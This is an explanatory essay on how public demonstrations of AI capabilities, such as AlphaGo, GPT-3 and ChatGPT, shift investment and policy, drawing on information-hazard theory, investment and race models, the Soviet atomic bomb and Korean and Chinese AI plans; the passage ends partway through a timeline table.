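# Demonstration effects in AI: how showing that a capability works draws investment and attention

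## What a demonstration effect is

In AI development, a demonstration effect is a change in what people fund, build or regulate that comes from seeing that a capability works, rather than learning how it works. Outsiders can get two things from a new AI system. The *technique* is everything a competent engineer would need to build the system again, such as the code, the design and the training recipe. The *signal* is the news that somebody has built it. A laboratory can keep its technique secret and still give away the signal, because anyone who watches the system perform learns that such a system can be built.

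News that a capability works can be valuable to a rival. A team that has spent two years on a hard problem does not know whether it is two months from success or attempting something impossible, and neither does the executive who pays for the work. Another team's success removes most of that doubt, even if that team shares no code or other technical knowledge. A working example that removes doubt is an existence proof, as the Hiroshima bomb was for nuclear weapons. The problem may then attract more money and staff, which may speed up AI development.

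### Data, ideas and attention

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) catalogued the ways true information can do harm, and his terms are the closest thing the subject has to a standard vocabulary. A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea that creates risk as it spreads, even without a detailed specification. For example, a well-prepared developer may need only the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb. Under the same heading, Bostrom notes that demonstrating that a nuclear bomb is possible helps imitators, because it raises the chance that one of them will try and succeed.

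An *attention hazard* is the added risk from the "mere drawing of attention to some particularly potent or relevant ideas or data", even when the open literature already contains them. Bostrom explains that somebody who wants to do harm faces an enormous number of options, most of them useless, so a pointer to the few potent ones saves a lot of work. An investor choosing among research programmes is in much the same position. Secrecy is not a reliable remedy, because a rival who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is worth having.

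These terms sort AI events fairly well. When a company publishes its source code or a model's weights (the numbers that fix how the model behaves), the risk is a data hazard. The company has shared the technique itself, so what others build with it is not a demonstration effect. A demonstration that settles an open question about feasibility is an idea hazard. One that only shows the wider public what specialists already knew is an attention hazard. The same event can be both, since it may tell a finance minister something new that a researcher already knew.

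Bostrom's clearest example of a demonstration moving a government is the Apollo programme, which fits neither heading. He lists it under embarrassment, as the United States' response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik 1. This simplifies the history somewhat, since President Kennedy set the goal of a moon landing in May 1961, more than three years after Sputnik and six weeks after Yuri Gagarin's flight. But the example illustrates how a demonstration can lead a rival to spend more because its status has suffered, even if it learns little about what is feasible.

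All these terms cover only harm, and Bostrom's paper does not try to weigh the harms of information against its benefits. A demonstration effect can be good or bad. A successful vaccine that draws money into vaccines for other diseases, for example, works through the same mechanism as the bomb. The typology also covers only true information, so it excludes rigged demonstrations, which can attract just as much money until someone discovers the deception.

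Six years later, Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* treated the subject more neutrally, separating openness about capabilities from openness about science and source code. This is roughly the distinction between signal and technique. The two kinds of openness can have opposite effects on the chance that a state will nationalise a leading project. Openness about capabilities makes nationalisation more likely because it shows a government when and where to step in, whereas published code spreads development across many firms and countries and leaves less to seize. Bostrom judged the overall effect of openness about capabilities to be mixed, since it gives societies more foresight and more time to adapt but worsens the race between developers in some models. The paper is armchair analysis, which Bostrom calls preliminary, and it doesn't estimate the size of any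 of these effects.

### Who watches, and what they can do

A demonstration has an effect only when people act on it. Investors can act fastest, buying shares within minutes and backing start-ups or lending money for data centres within months. Company executives can move staff and computing power between projects, or release a product they had held back. Their choices matter most for general AI when they run a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable general models of its day.

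Researchers and students respond more slowly, researchers by changing topic or employer and students by choosing a field. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how people who do impressive things with a technical approach make it more attractive to others, and how the approach may gather momentum as more of them join. The paper presents this as a way to promote safer kinds of AI, but the mechanism isn't limited to those.

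Governments can fund research, as the South Korean government promised to do within days of AlphaGo's victory. They can also regulate, block exports or take over a project, so they are the only audience that can force developers to slow down.

How much these people learn from a demonstration depends on what they believed before. The perception gap is the difference between what AI systems can do and what decision-makers think they can do. A demonstration can change beliefs most when that gap is wide. Someone who has already read the technical paper may learn almost nothing from the demonstration.

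### AlphaGo, GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Three systems supply most of the evidence.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaGo to play the board game Go. The program combined deep neural networks with search and reinforcement learning, a method of learning from trial and reward. DeepMind revealed it in January 2016, and in March it beat Lee Sedol, the holder of 18 world titles, by four games to one in a public match in Seoul.

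GPT-3 was a language model, a neural network that OpenAI trained to predict the next piece of a text. It had 175 billion adjustable parameters, over a hundred times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020 and from June let selected outsiders send it text through an online interface, while keeping the model itself private.

ChatGPT was a chatbot that ran on a later model from the same family, which OpenAI had trained further using people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI released it online on November 30, 2022, free to anyone who signed up.

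The mix of signal and technique was different each time. DeepMind had published a paper on AlphaGo's method in January, so the March match revealed little more about the technique. The match did provide new evidence of AlphaGo's strength, since the result surprised even DeepMind, according to its post on Google's blog. Over 200 million people watched, according to *From games to biology and beyond* by Demis Hassabis (2026), who co-founded DeepMind and runs it. The news also reached business readers through Fortune (2016), which reported the 4–1 score as a major feat for AI.

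With GPT-3, it is harder to separate the signal that something works from the technique for doing it. The main lesson was that a familiar kind of network gains new abilities when its builders make it much larger, which is also a good part of the method. A rival who believed this still needed the money, chips and engineers, but knew to spend the money on building a larger network.

ChatGPT comes closest to a demonstration that worked only by drawing attention. Programmers had been able to use similar models for months, and OpenAI had described the training method earlier that year. ChatGPT's release in November let anyone with a browser try one.

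### AI reasoning tools

AI reasoning tools are AI systems that help people find out what is true or make good decisions. Their builders also call the field "AI for epistemics". Familiar kinds include forecasting systems, research assistants and fact-checkers. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes some more unusual ones. One would flag persuasive but misleading sentences, another would look up how often a speaker has been right about a topic, and a third would answer a typed question with odds as good as a top human forecaster's. Forethought presents these as early sketches, partly in the hope that somebody will build them.

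Many of the people behind such tools came to them because they worried about AI itself. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden argued that hardly anyone powerful wants AI systems to take control of the world, so most of the risk of a takeover comes from "unforced errors" by people who underestimate the danger. Finnveden's estimate of the chance of a takeover would fall by more than half if people could be relied on to hold reasonable beliefs about that danger. The estimate is subjective and not based on a model, but it explains why someone who fears advanced AI might spend a career building AI tools.

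Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) concedes that the market will soon produce most of the valuable AI applications anyway, and that outside effort may bring some of them forward by only weeks or months. It argues that even this could matter, because a protective capability might then arrive before the threat it protects against. Speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that raise it is called differential development.

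Funders have acted on these arguments. In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered researchers and builders $25,000 to $50,000 each for twelve weeks of work on such tools. The foundation thought the tools "could be decisive in averting existential risk", meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. The call for applications is good evidence of what the foundation hoped the tools would do, but not that they do it.

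Some advocates of these tools want a demonstration effect like those of AlphaGo and ChatGPT. Finnveden hoped that early tools would impress frontier AI companies and governments as soon as possible, so that both would start to invest. *AI Tools for Existential Security* likewise suggests that the best way to speed up a later application is sometimes to build a near-term version "to encourage more investment". The intended investment is in reasoning tools, but an impressive forecasting tool might also make investors keener on AI in general, and some of their money would then go to the systems that worry the tools' builders.

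### Three questions

Claims about demonstration effects tend to pack several claims into one. Ten years after the Seoul match, Hassabis wrote that it "sparked the modern AI revolution", and in the same piece Lee Sedol called AlphaGo's lesson "a clear signal to humanity". Hassabis has an obvious interest in that story, which does not make it false. Checking it, or any claim like it, takes three questions:

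1. Did resources move?
2. Did the demonstration move them?
3. Did those resources speed up general AI?

"Resources" here means money, staff, computing power and official effort. Attention alone does not count. According to Google's post, after AlphaGo's win a hashtag about the match drew 200 million page views on the Chinese network Sina Weibo, and sales of Go boards surged in Korea. Both are signs of public attention, but neither is evidence about AI budgets.

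The claim that the demonstration moved the resources depends on the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Spending on AI was already rising before all three events, so a rise afterwards proves little. A company that announces a large AI budget a month after ChatGPT's release may have approved half of it the summer before. Several laboratories were working on chatbots in 2022, so the sensible counterfactual to ChatGPT is one in which the public met a good chatbot somewhat later, perhaps from another company, rather than one in which the capability never appeared.

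DeepMind's own next step shows how easily the questions can have different answers. Hassabis recalls knowing, at the moment of victory, that the technology was ready for scientific problems, and the laboratory went on to work on protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape. Resources did move, but DeepMind already owned the technique, so its change of direction is little evidence of how the signal alone can affect outsiders. The resulting system, AlphaFold, is a specialised tool, and its success does not by itself bring general AI any closer.

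In the last question, *acceleration* means reaching a given level of general AI capability earlier than would have happened without the demonstration. If AI reaches that level at date T, and would otherwise have reached it at date T*, the acceleration is T* − T. For example, if a level is reached in June 2030 instead of December 2030, the acceleration is six months. It can be zero if the new money goes into products that do nothing for general capability, or negative if the demonstration alarms a government into setting strict limits or draws good researchers into unproductive work. Acceleration also depends on the level in question. A demonstration that brings a year's spending forward might make the next generation of models arrive several months sooner but have almost no effect on when a system twenty years away arrives, because by then budgets may have grown to the size they would have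 reached anyway.

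## How a demonstration can change a decision to invest

Suppose an investor can pay c to pursue a prize worth V, and anyone who pays will win the prize if the goal is reachable. If the investor believes the goal is reachable with probability p, the average return is pV. The investment then makes sense if pV > c, or p > c/V, so c/V is the investor's threshold. A demonstration that raises p to p′ changes the decision only if the threshold lies between p and p′.

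Suppose a prize is worth 100 and pursuing it costs 30, so investing is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 0.3. An investor who puts the chance at 0.2 expects to get back 20 and stays out. Then another company shows a working system, and the investor's estimate rises to 0.9. The expected return is now 90, so the investor spends the 30 despite having learned nothing about how the system works.

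A second investor faces the same prize and cost but follows the research closely and already put p at 0.8. The demonstration raises this investor's expected return from 80 to 90 but doesn't change the decision, because the investor had put the money in long before. It also doesn't change the decision of a third investor, who would have to spend 95, because the expected return is only 90 even when p is 0.9.

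The first two investors differ only in their perception gap, since only the first one's beliefs lagged far behind what AI systems could do. So the size of a demonstration effect depends on how out of date the audience is, and on how much money belongs to people whose thresholds fall inside the gap. Even a fairly ordinary system can prompt a large investment if it is the first that a finance minister has tried.

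The model leaves out a lot. Few budgets are all-or-nothing, so the second investor might respond by doubling the stake. A demonstration can also change V or c instead of p. A chatbot with millions of users shows there is a market, which raises V. A developer who reveals what a system cost to train gives rivals a better estimate of c. Either change moves the threshold and can draw in investors who never doubted that the technology would work.

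### How much is extra, and for how long

Beliefs usually catch up without a demonstration, as papers circulate and people talk to each other. The lasting effect of a demonstration is therefore roughly the extra investment per year multiplied by the number of years the gap would otherwise have stayed open. If the first investor spends 30 a year and would have been convinced in six months anyway, the demonstration added 15. If convincing them would have taken five years, it added 150. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that the gap before ChatGPT would have closed anyway. His argument is about how long the gap would have lasted, not how much investment ChatGPT added per year.

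The product is only a first approximation. It will be too low if early investment funds results that attract more investment, as it may. Early investors may also compete for a fixed supply of chips and mostly push up their price, which would make the estimate too high.

The extra investment also has to be counted net of whatever it displaces. A budget can double in a year, but training a researcher takes several, so an application that suddenly becomes popular gets much of its staff from other applications. If a demonstration draws fifty engineers into one kind of product, and forty of them were already building other AI systems, the field has gained ten engineers. If the forty were working on general AI, that work may slow down. It could also slow down if people leave frontier labs to build reasoning tools.

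### Copying other investors

Many investors cannot judge an AI system for themselves, so they watch what other investors do. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) analyzes what happens when everyone does this. In its simplest model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that costs 1/2 and is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. Each person sees what the earlier ones chose, but not why, and has a private hint about the value that is right more often than not. People adopt if the expected value exceeds the cost, which is the threshold rule again with V = 1 and c = 1/2.

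The first person follows their own hint. The second can infer the first person's hint from that choice, and tosses a coin if the two hints conflict. If both adopt, the third person will adopt even with an unfavourable hint, because the two earlier choices outweigh it. The fourth person therefore learns nothing new from the third choice and also adopts whatever their own hint, as does everyone after. This is an informational cascade, and it can just as easily lead people to refuse.

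Cascades start quickly. Even if the hints are barely better than a coin toss, the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is below 0.1 percent. When the hints are right 75 percent of the time, about 19 percent of cascades still settle on the wrong choice, however many people join.

A field of research could stay underfunded for this reason. A few early funders turn it down, later ones take the refusals as evidence, and soon a hundred funders have said no based on two or three opinions. In the calculation above, the perception gap closed by itself because people kept learning, but in a cascade they learn nothing from each other, so the gap may stay open for a long time. A demonstration that closes it therefore has a larger effect.

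Even a modest demonstration may change a decision to invest. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that a piece of public news can break a cascade even if it is less informative than one person's private hint, because the cascade rests on only a few people's hints. They also calculated that in a queue of a thousand people whose hints are each right 75 percent of the time, the chance of ending up in the right cascade rises from 81 percent with no public news to 86 percent with an average of one item, and to 98 percent with ten.

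Bikhchandani and colleagues take some of their real cases from farming. Iowa farmers who took up hybrid corn between 1928 and 1941 had known about it for nine years, on average, before they planted it. As a possible explanation, the researchers suggest that fresh news of its effectiveness turned a cascade of refusals into one of adoption. In a New Mexico village with 84 growers, the share planting a new hybrid rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947, then fell to 3 percent by 1949. The hybrid yielded three times as much as the old seed, but the villagers decided that it tasted worse. An investment boom that consists mostly of people copying each other could collapse in the same way after one well-publicised disappointment.

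The cascade model assumes that nobody's payoff depends on what the others do. This assumption fits farmers better than AI companies, because an AI company that follows a successful rival has to compete with it.

### When a rival gets there first

Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, pointed out that a rival's success at an intermediate stage of a research race can both discourage and encourage a firm. The rival is now ahead, but its success also suggests that the project is easier than the firm had feared, a reaction Choi sums up as "If you can do that, why not me?" Conversely, in the model from *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui 1997), firms grow more pessimistic as time passes without a breakthrough, cut their research and may leave the race altogether.

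A rival's progress can encourage competitors by showing that a goal is feasible, but it can also discourage them by showing that the rival is closer to winning. *Designing Dynamic Contests*, by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, calls these the encouragement effect and the competition effect. The paper models a contest with two stages, of which only the first might be impossible. If everyone already knows that the first stage can be done, a rival's progress can only discourage. The more doubt there is about feasibility, the more a rival's progress can encourage.

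The threshold model can account for this by adding w, the chance of winning the prize if the goal is reachable. The condition for investing becomes pwV > c. With V still at 100 and c at 30, a believer with p at 0.8 and w at 0.5 expects a return of 40 and invests. A rival then demonstrates a working system, which raises p to 1 but cuts w to 0.25. The expected return drops to 25 and the believer quits. A doubter who started with p at 0.2 stays out both before and after the demonstration. If the rival's lead is smaller and w falls only to 0.4, the believer stays and the doubter joins. A demonstration can therefore reduce or increase the number of competitors, depending on how far ahead the demonstrator looks.

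Mostagir, Chen and Yeckehzaare tested the two effects in a laboratory experiment with 360 students, described in *Information Provision in Dynamic Contests*. Pairs of students raced to solve two puzzles. In each, they had to pick items that reached a target value without exceeding a weight limit. The first to solve both won $5 and the other got nothing, but a player who quit in time could earn $1 on a separate puzzle. The experimenters told the players that the first puzzle had a 0, 20 or 40 percent chance of being impossible. Some players learned immediately when their opponent solved the first puzzle, while others heard nothing until the contest ended.

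Mostagir and colleagues found no evidence that an opponent's progress encouraged players to continue. Players who learned they were behind tended to quit, even though the opponent's progress proved that the puzzle had a solution. Some players did quit because they doubted the puzzle could be solved, but they were mostly those who could not see how their opponent was doing.

This counts against the simple claim that an existence proof always draws people in, but the experiment was a hard test of that claim. No participant started with p below 0.6, so the perception gap was never wide. Second place paid nothing, whereas a company that comes second in AI can still sell its model. Because players could also get $1 elsewhere, one who fell behind had good reason to leave unless the chance of catching up was better than about one in five.

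Firms that understand these effects can also choose what to show. In the model in *Strategic R and D success announcements* (1995), a firm announces a first-stage success if it comes early enough in the race and suppresses it otherwise. If AI companies behave at all like this, they choose which demonstrations outsiders see, and when. A surge of investment after a demonstration may then be partly due to when the company chose to give it.

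### Knowing where the others stand

A demonstration also shows rivals how capable the demonstrator is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how that knowledge affects a race for powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster that hurts everyone. The teams' enmity ranges from 0, if they don't mind who wins, to 1, if they consider a rival's success as bad as the disaster.

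When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level equals its gap to the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a leader with a gap of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2 and so runs an 80 percent risk of disaster. A leader with a gap of 1 or more can be completely safe, because catching up would be too risky for the second team to try.

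For two teams at full enmity, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give a risk of zero if neither team knows either capability, a third if each knows only its own, and five-twelfths if both know both. At low enmity, knowing both capabilities can be safer than each team knowing only its own. At every level of enmity, knowing neither is at least as safe as the other two cases.

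Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to this model, so the stronger side does not always win. They found that learning a rival's strength has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart in strength compete less, and states that discover they are close cut safety to get ahead. The second effect is larger only if a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Otherwise, public knowledge makes the race safer than private knowledge does. They concede that it is hard to measure how decisive a small lead is, and in a race to build AI it may or may not be decisive enough for the second effect to be larger.

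Neither model includes investment. Capability is fixed from the start, and the teams decide only how much caution to give up. The models are still relevant, because a company that tests less and releases sooner accelerates AI even if it raises no money. But they are not evidence that a demonstration increases budgets.

Emery-Xu and colleagues draw on historical cases that are suggestive at best. They treat Sputnik as a public demonstration in a close race. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but he reversed course after the Soviet launch in October 1957. The United States had its own satellite in orbit by the end of January 1958. They use the missile race of the same years as an example of a wide gap with poor information. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", and the Americans believed they were far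 behind. By 1961 the United States had built 40 intercontinental missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States might have held back if the Soviets had proved their claims.

That is hard to believe, because the rocket that launched Sputnik was a Soviet intercontinental missile, so the Soviets had shown the world at least one that worked. In both cases the Americans thought they had fallen behind a rival they feared, and spent heavily to catch up. This pair of cases is therefore poor evidence that trailing rivals sometimes drop out. South Africa better illustrates what happens when rivals see no demonstration. It built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990, and no rival responded with a programme of its own.

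### Hiroshima and the Soviet bomb

The destruction of Hiroshima on August 6, 1945 is the standard existence proof. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, who wrote the official American history of the bomb project, recalled that scientists everywhere knew the basic principles before the project began. They knew that neutrons split uranium, releasing more neutrons that might sustain a chain reaction, and they understood the methods for separating the right kind of uranium. But they did not know whether all this could produce a usable weapon until Hiroshima was bombed. Smyth wrote, "This was the great disclosure, an atomic bomb could be made."

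Smyth thought that American publications and spying had helped the Soviet Union build an atomic bomb much less than knowing the basic principles and being certain that a bomb would work. This is a strong statement of the demonstration effect from someone close to the events, but it also suited Smyth, whose own report was the main publication suspected of helping the Soviets.

The Soviet record only partly supports the idea that a demonstration can change a decision to invest. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001), which draws on Russian sources that appeared after the Cold War, describes a project that began well before Hiroshima. The physicist Georgi Flerov noticed that papers on uranium fission had vanished from American, British and German journals, concluded that those countries were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin in 1942. An intelligence officer, Leonid Kvasnikov, drew the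 same conclusion and told Soviet agents abroad to find the laboratories. The absence of papers had acted as a signal, as Bostrom warned that attempts at secrecy can.

By then an agent in London had reported that British experts thought a bomb possible within two years, but Stalin suspected a trick to make the Soviet Union waste resources during the war. In February 1943 the government set up a small project under the physicist Igor Kurchatov. In April 1944 its central laboratory employed 74 people, 25 of them scientists. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), drawing on the work of the historian David Holloway, recounts that Soviet leaders knew a good deal about the American effort but felt no urgency, even on the eve of the first American test. A KGB officer attributed this to the doubts of Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police.

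The Soviet bomb program comes close to a natural experiment on the difference between knowing that a bomb works and knowing how to build one. Soviet spies were already delivering large amounts of technical information before Hiroshima, but Soviet leaders did not trust it enough to pay for a bomb. On August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that made the bomb the country's first priority and set up a committee with sweeping powers under Beria. Physics Today also dates the change to a high-priority industrial effort to the weeks after Hiroshima. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

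The sequence fits the threshold model well, but a rise in p is only one explanation for it. Hiroshima also raised V. According to Shamberg, Stalin feared that the Americans would use their new weapon to dictate terms, so a Soviet bomb was worth far more once the United States had one and had shown that it would use it. Meanwhile, c had fallen because the war with Germany had ended in May, freeing engineers and steel. All three variables changed in favour of investment in the same summer.

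Before Hiroshima, Soviet intelligence had already told Stalin about the July 16 American test in New Mexico, and President Truman had mentioned a powerful new weapon to him at the Potsdam conference later that month. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History describes Soviet work as accelerating quickly in 1945, especially after word of the test. The decree came only five weeks after the test, so it is impossible to say how much the bombing itself influenced the decision.

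According to *Time* magazine, however, a study by RAND, an American research organisation, concluded that the Soviets had been convinced long before July 1945 that atomic weapons were well worth trying for. The threshold model suggests that Hiroshima could still have mattered. A laboratory with 74 employees costs so little, next to the value of a bomb, that a government should pay for one even if it thinks success unlikely. Mines, reactors and whole closed cities cost far more, so a government needs to be much more confident before it pays for them. The Soviet leaders seem to have become confident enough to pay for the laboratory in 1943 and for the rest in August 1945.

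Information about the technique was also public by then. The United States published the Smyth Report on August 12, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Secrecy Unveiled* (2014). The report described the main sites and the physics behind the bomb but left out many practical secrets, such as the barriers used to separate uranium at Oak Ridge and an effect of xenon gas that had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors at Hanford. The Soviets translated it quickly and, according to The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, even noticed differences between its editions. Stalin's decree came only eight days after the report's release, so the report can hardly explain the decision to build a bomb, but both it and the spies may well have saved time afterwards.

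The American project shows that a government can cross the higher threshold without a demonstration. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, estimates in 1939 and 1940 of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 better measurements had narrowed the range enough for the Americans to forecast when they would have a weapon, and by 1944 the project cost 0.4 percent of national income. Fear of a German bomb had made V very large, but that fear rested on a mistake about Germany's position. Albert Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing had he known the Germans would fail.

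## What governments did after AlphaGo

AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol ended on March 15, 2016, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. Two days later, the South Korean government responded by promising to spend 1 trillion won (about $840 million at the time) on AI by 2020. China published a national AI plan in July 2017, and two professors who had advised on it called AlphaGo's success a "Sputnik moment".

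The evidence on both countries consists mostly of policy documents and the recollections of people who took part. Policy documents record what a government promised and when, but rarely what it would have done otherwise. Participants can explain why they acted, but an adviser who wants more money for AI has an incentive to describe a foreign success as a national emergency. Timing can also mislead. A minister with a half-finished AI plan has good reason to publish it while the whole country is talking about AI, so when a plan appears days after a match, the match may have prompted the plan or only brought it more attention. The most useful document would be a forecast of what the government was going to spend anyway, and South Korea has something close to one.

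### South Korea's trillion won

The Korean plan centred on a new research institute near Seoul. According to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*, the science ministry wanted it to be a "pivot" for the country's AI research. Private companies would set it up, and the government would then pay for its core projects. President Park Geun-hye also announced a council to reform national research and development. Futurism's *Boosting AI in South Korea* listed six companies that had agreed to join, including Samsung, Naver and Hyundai Motor, each with a planned contribution of about 3 billion won. Their combined contribution of about 18 billion won was less than 2 percent of the government's figure.

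Most of the money the government promised was not new. The 2016 budget already contained 135.2 billion won for AI research. Lee Dong-wook, a researcher at KISTEP, the state institute that plans science spending, examined priorities for AI investment in *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구* (2016). The study projected that annual spending would grow to 166.4 billion won in 2020 and total 744 billion over the five years. By that projection, about 260 billion of the promised trillion was additional, and the government might well have spent the other roughly three-quarters even if AlphaGo had lost.

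An extra 260 billion won is still a substantial sum. If the government spread the rest of its pledge evenly over 2017 to 2020, it would spend 216 billion won a year, 60 percent more than in 2016 and 42 percent more than the average Lee Dong-wook projected for those years. But the study gives no reason for its growth rates, which work out at about 5 percent a year. If the AI budget would have grown faster than that without the match, less of the trillion won was new.

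The government counted brain science as AI, and it was the largest item in the 2016 AI budget, at 47.6 billion won. Machine learning, the family of methods behind AlphaGo, got 2.9 billion, or about 2 percent of the total. Lee Dong-wook surveyed experts, who rated machine learning the most important of the core AI technologies, and the study recommended giving it a large share of the extra money. If the government took that advice, the match could have greatly changed Korean machine-learning research, even with only a moderate change in the total budget. If the extra money was instead divided as before, it would have helped neuroscience much more than general AI.

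Some of the money probably paid for work already under way. Lee Dong-wook describes fierce competition for the new funds among ministries and companies, with some people relabelling existing projects as AI. In August 2016 the government also chose AI as one of five national "growth engines", with its own 768-billion-won project. The study does not show how far this overlaps with the trillion won, so the two amounts cannot simply be added.

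AlphaGo may explain only part of the increase. Lee Dong-wook, who as a state planner was in a good position to know, presents the March strategy as a response to the public interest that the match created, but interest in AI policy predated the match. Kim Byung-woon, a researcher at a state electronics institute, submitted *인공지능 동향분석과 국가차원 정책제언* (2016) to a journal on February 15, three weeks before the first game. The paper compares AI policy in the leading countries and calls for long-term basic research, help with commercialisation and a reform of how the Korean government manages the field. A report from JST, the Japanese government's science and technology agency, mentions another influence on Korean policy besides the "AlphaGo shock", the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", which the World Economic Forum had put on the agenda of its January 2016 annual meeting in Davos. The phrase was a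 slogan of Korean science policy for years.

Two days is also very little time to design a five-year programme and recruit six large companies. Officials must have either had some of the plan ready or announced a round number and worked out the details later. The relabelled projects suggest that they worked out much of the plan after the announcement.

South Korea's commitment to AI outlasted the excitement over AlphaGo. In May 2016 the government added AI to its national technology strategy and promised to use it at the 2018 Winter Olympics, according to ETNews, a Korean technology newspaper. The research institute opened in October, according to a chronology by SPRi, a Korean software policy institute, and a long-term national plan followed in December. Park lost office in March 2017, but the next government continued the effort. In May 2018 it announced 2.2 trillion won for AI research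 and infrastructure by 2022, according to OpenGov Asia. Its aims included catching up with neighbouring countries and depending less on foreign technology, which were reasons to spend regardless of the AlphaGo match.

Critics thought the response was shallow. About a year after the match, Korea Exposé, an English-language magazine, described the trillion won as support for a "huge buzzword". Analysts quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* said that despite all the talk about AI, Korean developers were far behind and would probably struggle to keep up with China and the United States. In *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society* (2018), Mi-seon Maeng of Seoul National University studied the people who used the phrases "AlphaGo shock" and "Fourth Industrial Revolution" and the rhetoric they built on them.

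Ten years on, Korean newspapers mostly treat the AlphaGo match as a missed chance. *10 Years Since the 'Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo Moment'* (2025), a column in the Asia Business Daily, urged readers to reflect on why the country had failed to make full use of the "Lee Sedol effect". *Partnering with Google DeepMind to Make a Leap Forward* (2026), a Financial News editorial on a visit by Hassabis to Seoul, said Korea was the epicentre of the shock but responded slowly. The editorial describes Korea as a latecomer with a large gap to close, citing figures from Stanford's AI Index that credit American institutions with 40 major AI models and Chinese ones with 15. Both pieces argue for more effort now, which gives them a reason to stress past neglect, but it is hard to find anyone who thinks the 2016 funding put Korea at the frontier.

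On December 2, 2026, South Korea's National Assembly passed a budget for 2027 that includes 9.4 trillion won for AI (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부*, ZDNet Korea). That one-year figure is more than nine times the government's five-year pledge of 2016. The two totals surely cover different things, and prices have risen, but no plausible correction would close a gap of that size. AlphaGo alone did not persuade the government to spend on this scale.

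### China's "Sputnik moment"

China's cabinet, the State Council, released a far more ambitious plan in July 2017, the New Generation AI Development Plan. It called for China's AI industry to match the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some fields by 2025 and make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The 2020 target for the core industry was an output of 150 billion yuan, about ten times its estimated size in 2017.

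The best-known evidence that AlphaGo prompted the Chinese government's AI plan appears in Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018). Two professors whom the government had consulted on the plan called AlphaGo a "Sputnik moment" that made officials immediately reconsider their AI strategy. Ding takes this from a 2017 article by the journalist Paul Mozur, so the claim is third-hand. The professors' closeness to the drafting makes their account more credible, but they also worked in a field that stood to gain from official alarm, and a scientist would choose the Sputnik comparison to justify a large budget.

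There is better evidence that AlphaGo influenced the Chinese military. In *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017), Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese armed forces, observed that the People's Liberation Army usually learns from other countries' wars, but that a game had influenced its thinking on AI. Senior officers and military scholars held seminars on the match. At one in April 2016, people from the Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, discussed what AlphaGo meant for command decisions. They were impressed that a program could handle complex tactics and strategy, and some later anticipated combat too fast for human commanders to follow.

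An internal seminar is more convincing evidence than a remark to a journalist, because it isn't meant for the foreign press. This one shows that people with influence over military budgets paid attention to the match within weeks and drew a lesson from it that went well beyond Go, but not that they then bought anything. Ding notes that the Chinese military had already begun to put more money into AI after 2014, when the United States announced its "Third Offset" strategy of keeping ahead through advanced technology. Some of the effect that people credit to the match therefore came from that announcement.

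National pride may have played a part too, as it did for the United States after Sputnik. A Western company's program had mastered a game that comes from China. When AlphaGo played Ke Jie, the world's top player, in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017, censors banned live broadcasts. Ding suggests that the authorities feared another humiliation and that the matches may have led them to link AI with the standing of great powers. Kania offers a more mundane explanation for the ban, that it was about Google, whose services China blocked.

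Ding nevertheless calls it a myth that Chinese AI planning began with the 2017 plan, and most of the study's evidence on policy suggests that AlphaGo did not have a large effect. The government had promoted home-grown technology through large state projects since 2006. In 2015 it launched Internet Plus, a programme to spread digital technology through the economy, and soon added an AI plan to it. In the private sector, more new AI companies appeared in China from 2014 to 2016, and investors put more money into them, than in all earlier years combined. The figures do not show how much of this growth came in the nine months of 2016 after the match, but it clearly began before.

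The timeline below lists the evidence for and against in chronological order. The dates come from Ding, except the May date for the Internet Plus AI plan, which comes from SPRi.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | The United States announces the Third Offset; the Chinese military begins to invest more in AI |
| 2014–2016 | New AI companies and investment in China exceed the total for all earlier years |
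| 2015 | China launches Internet Plus |
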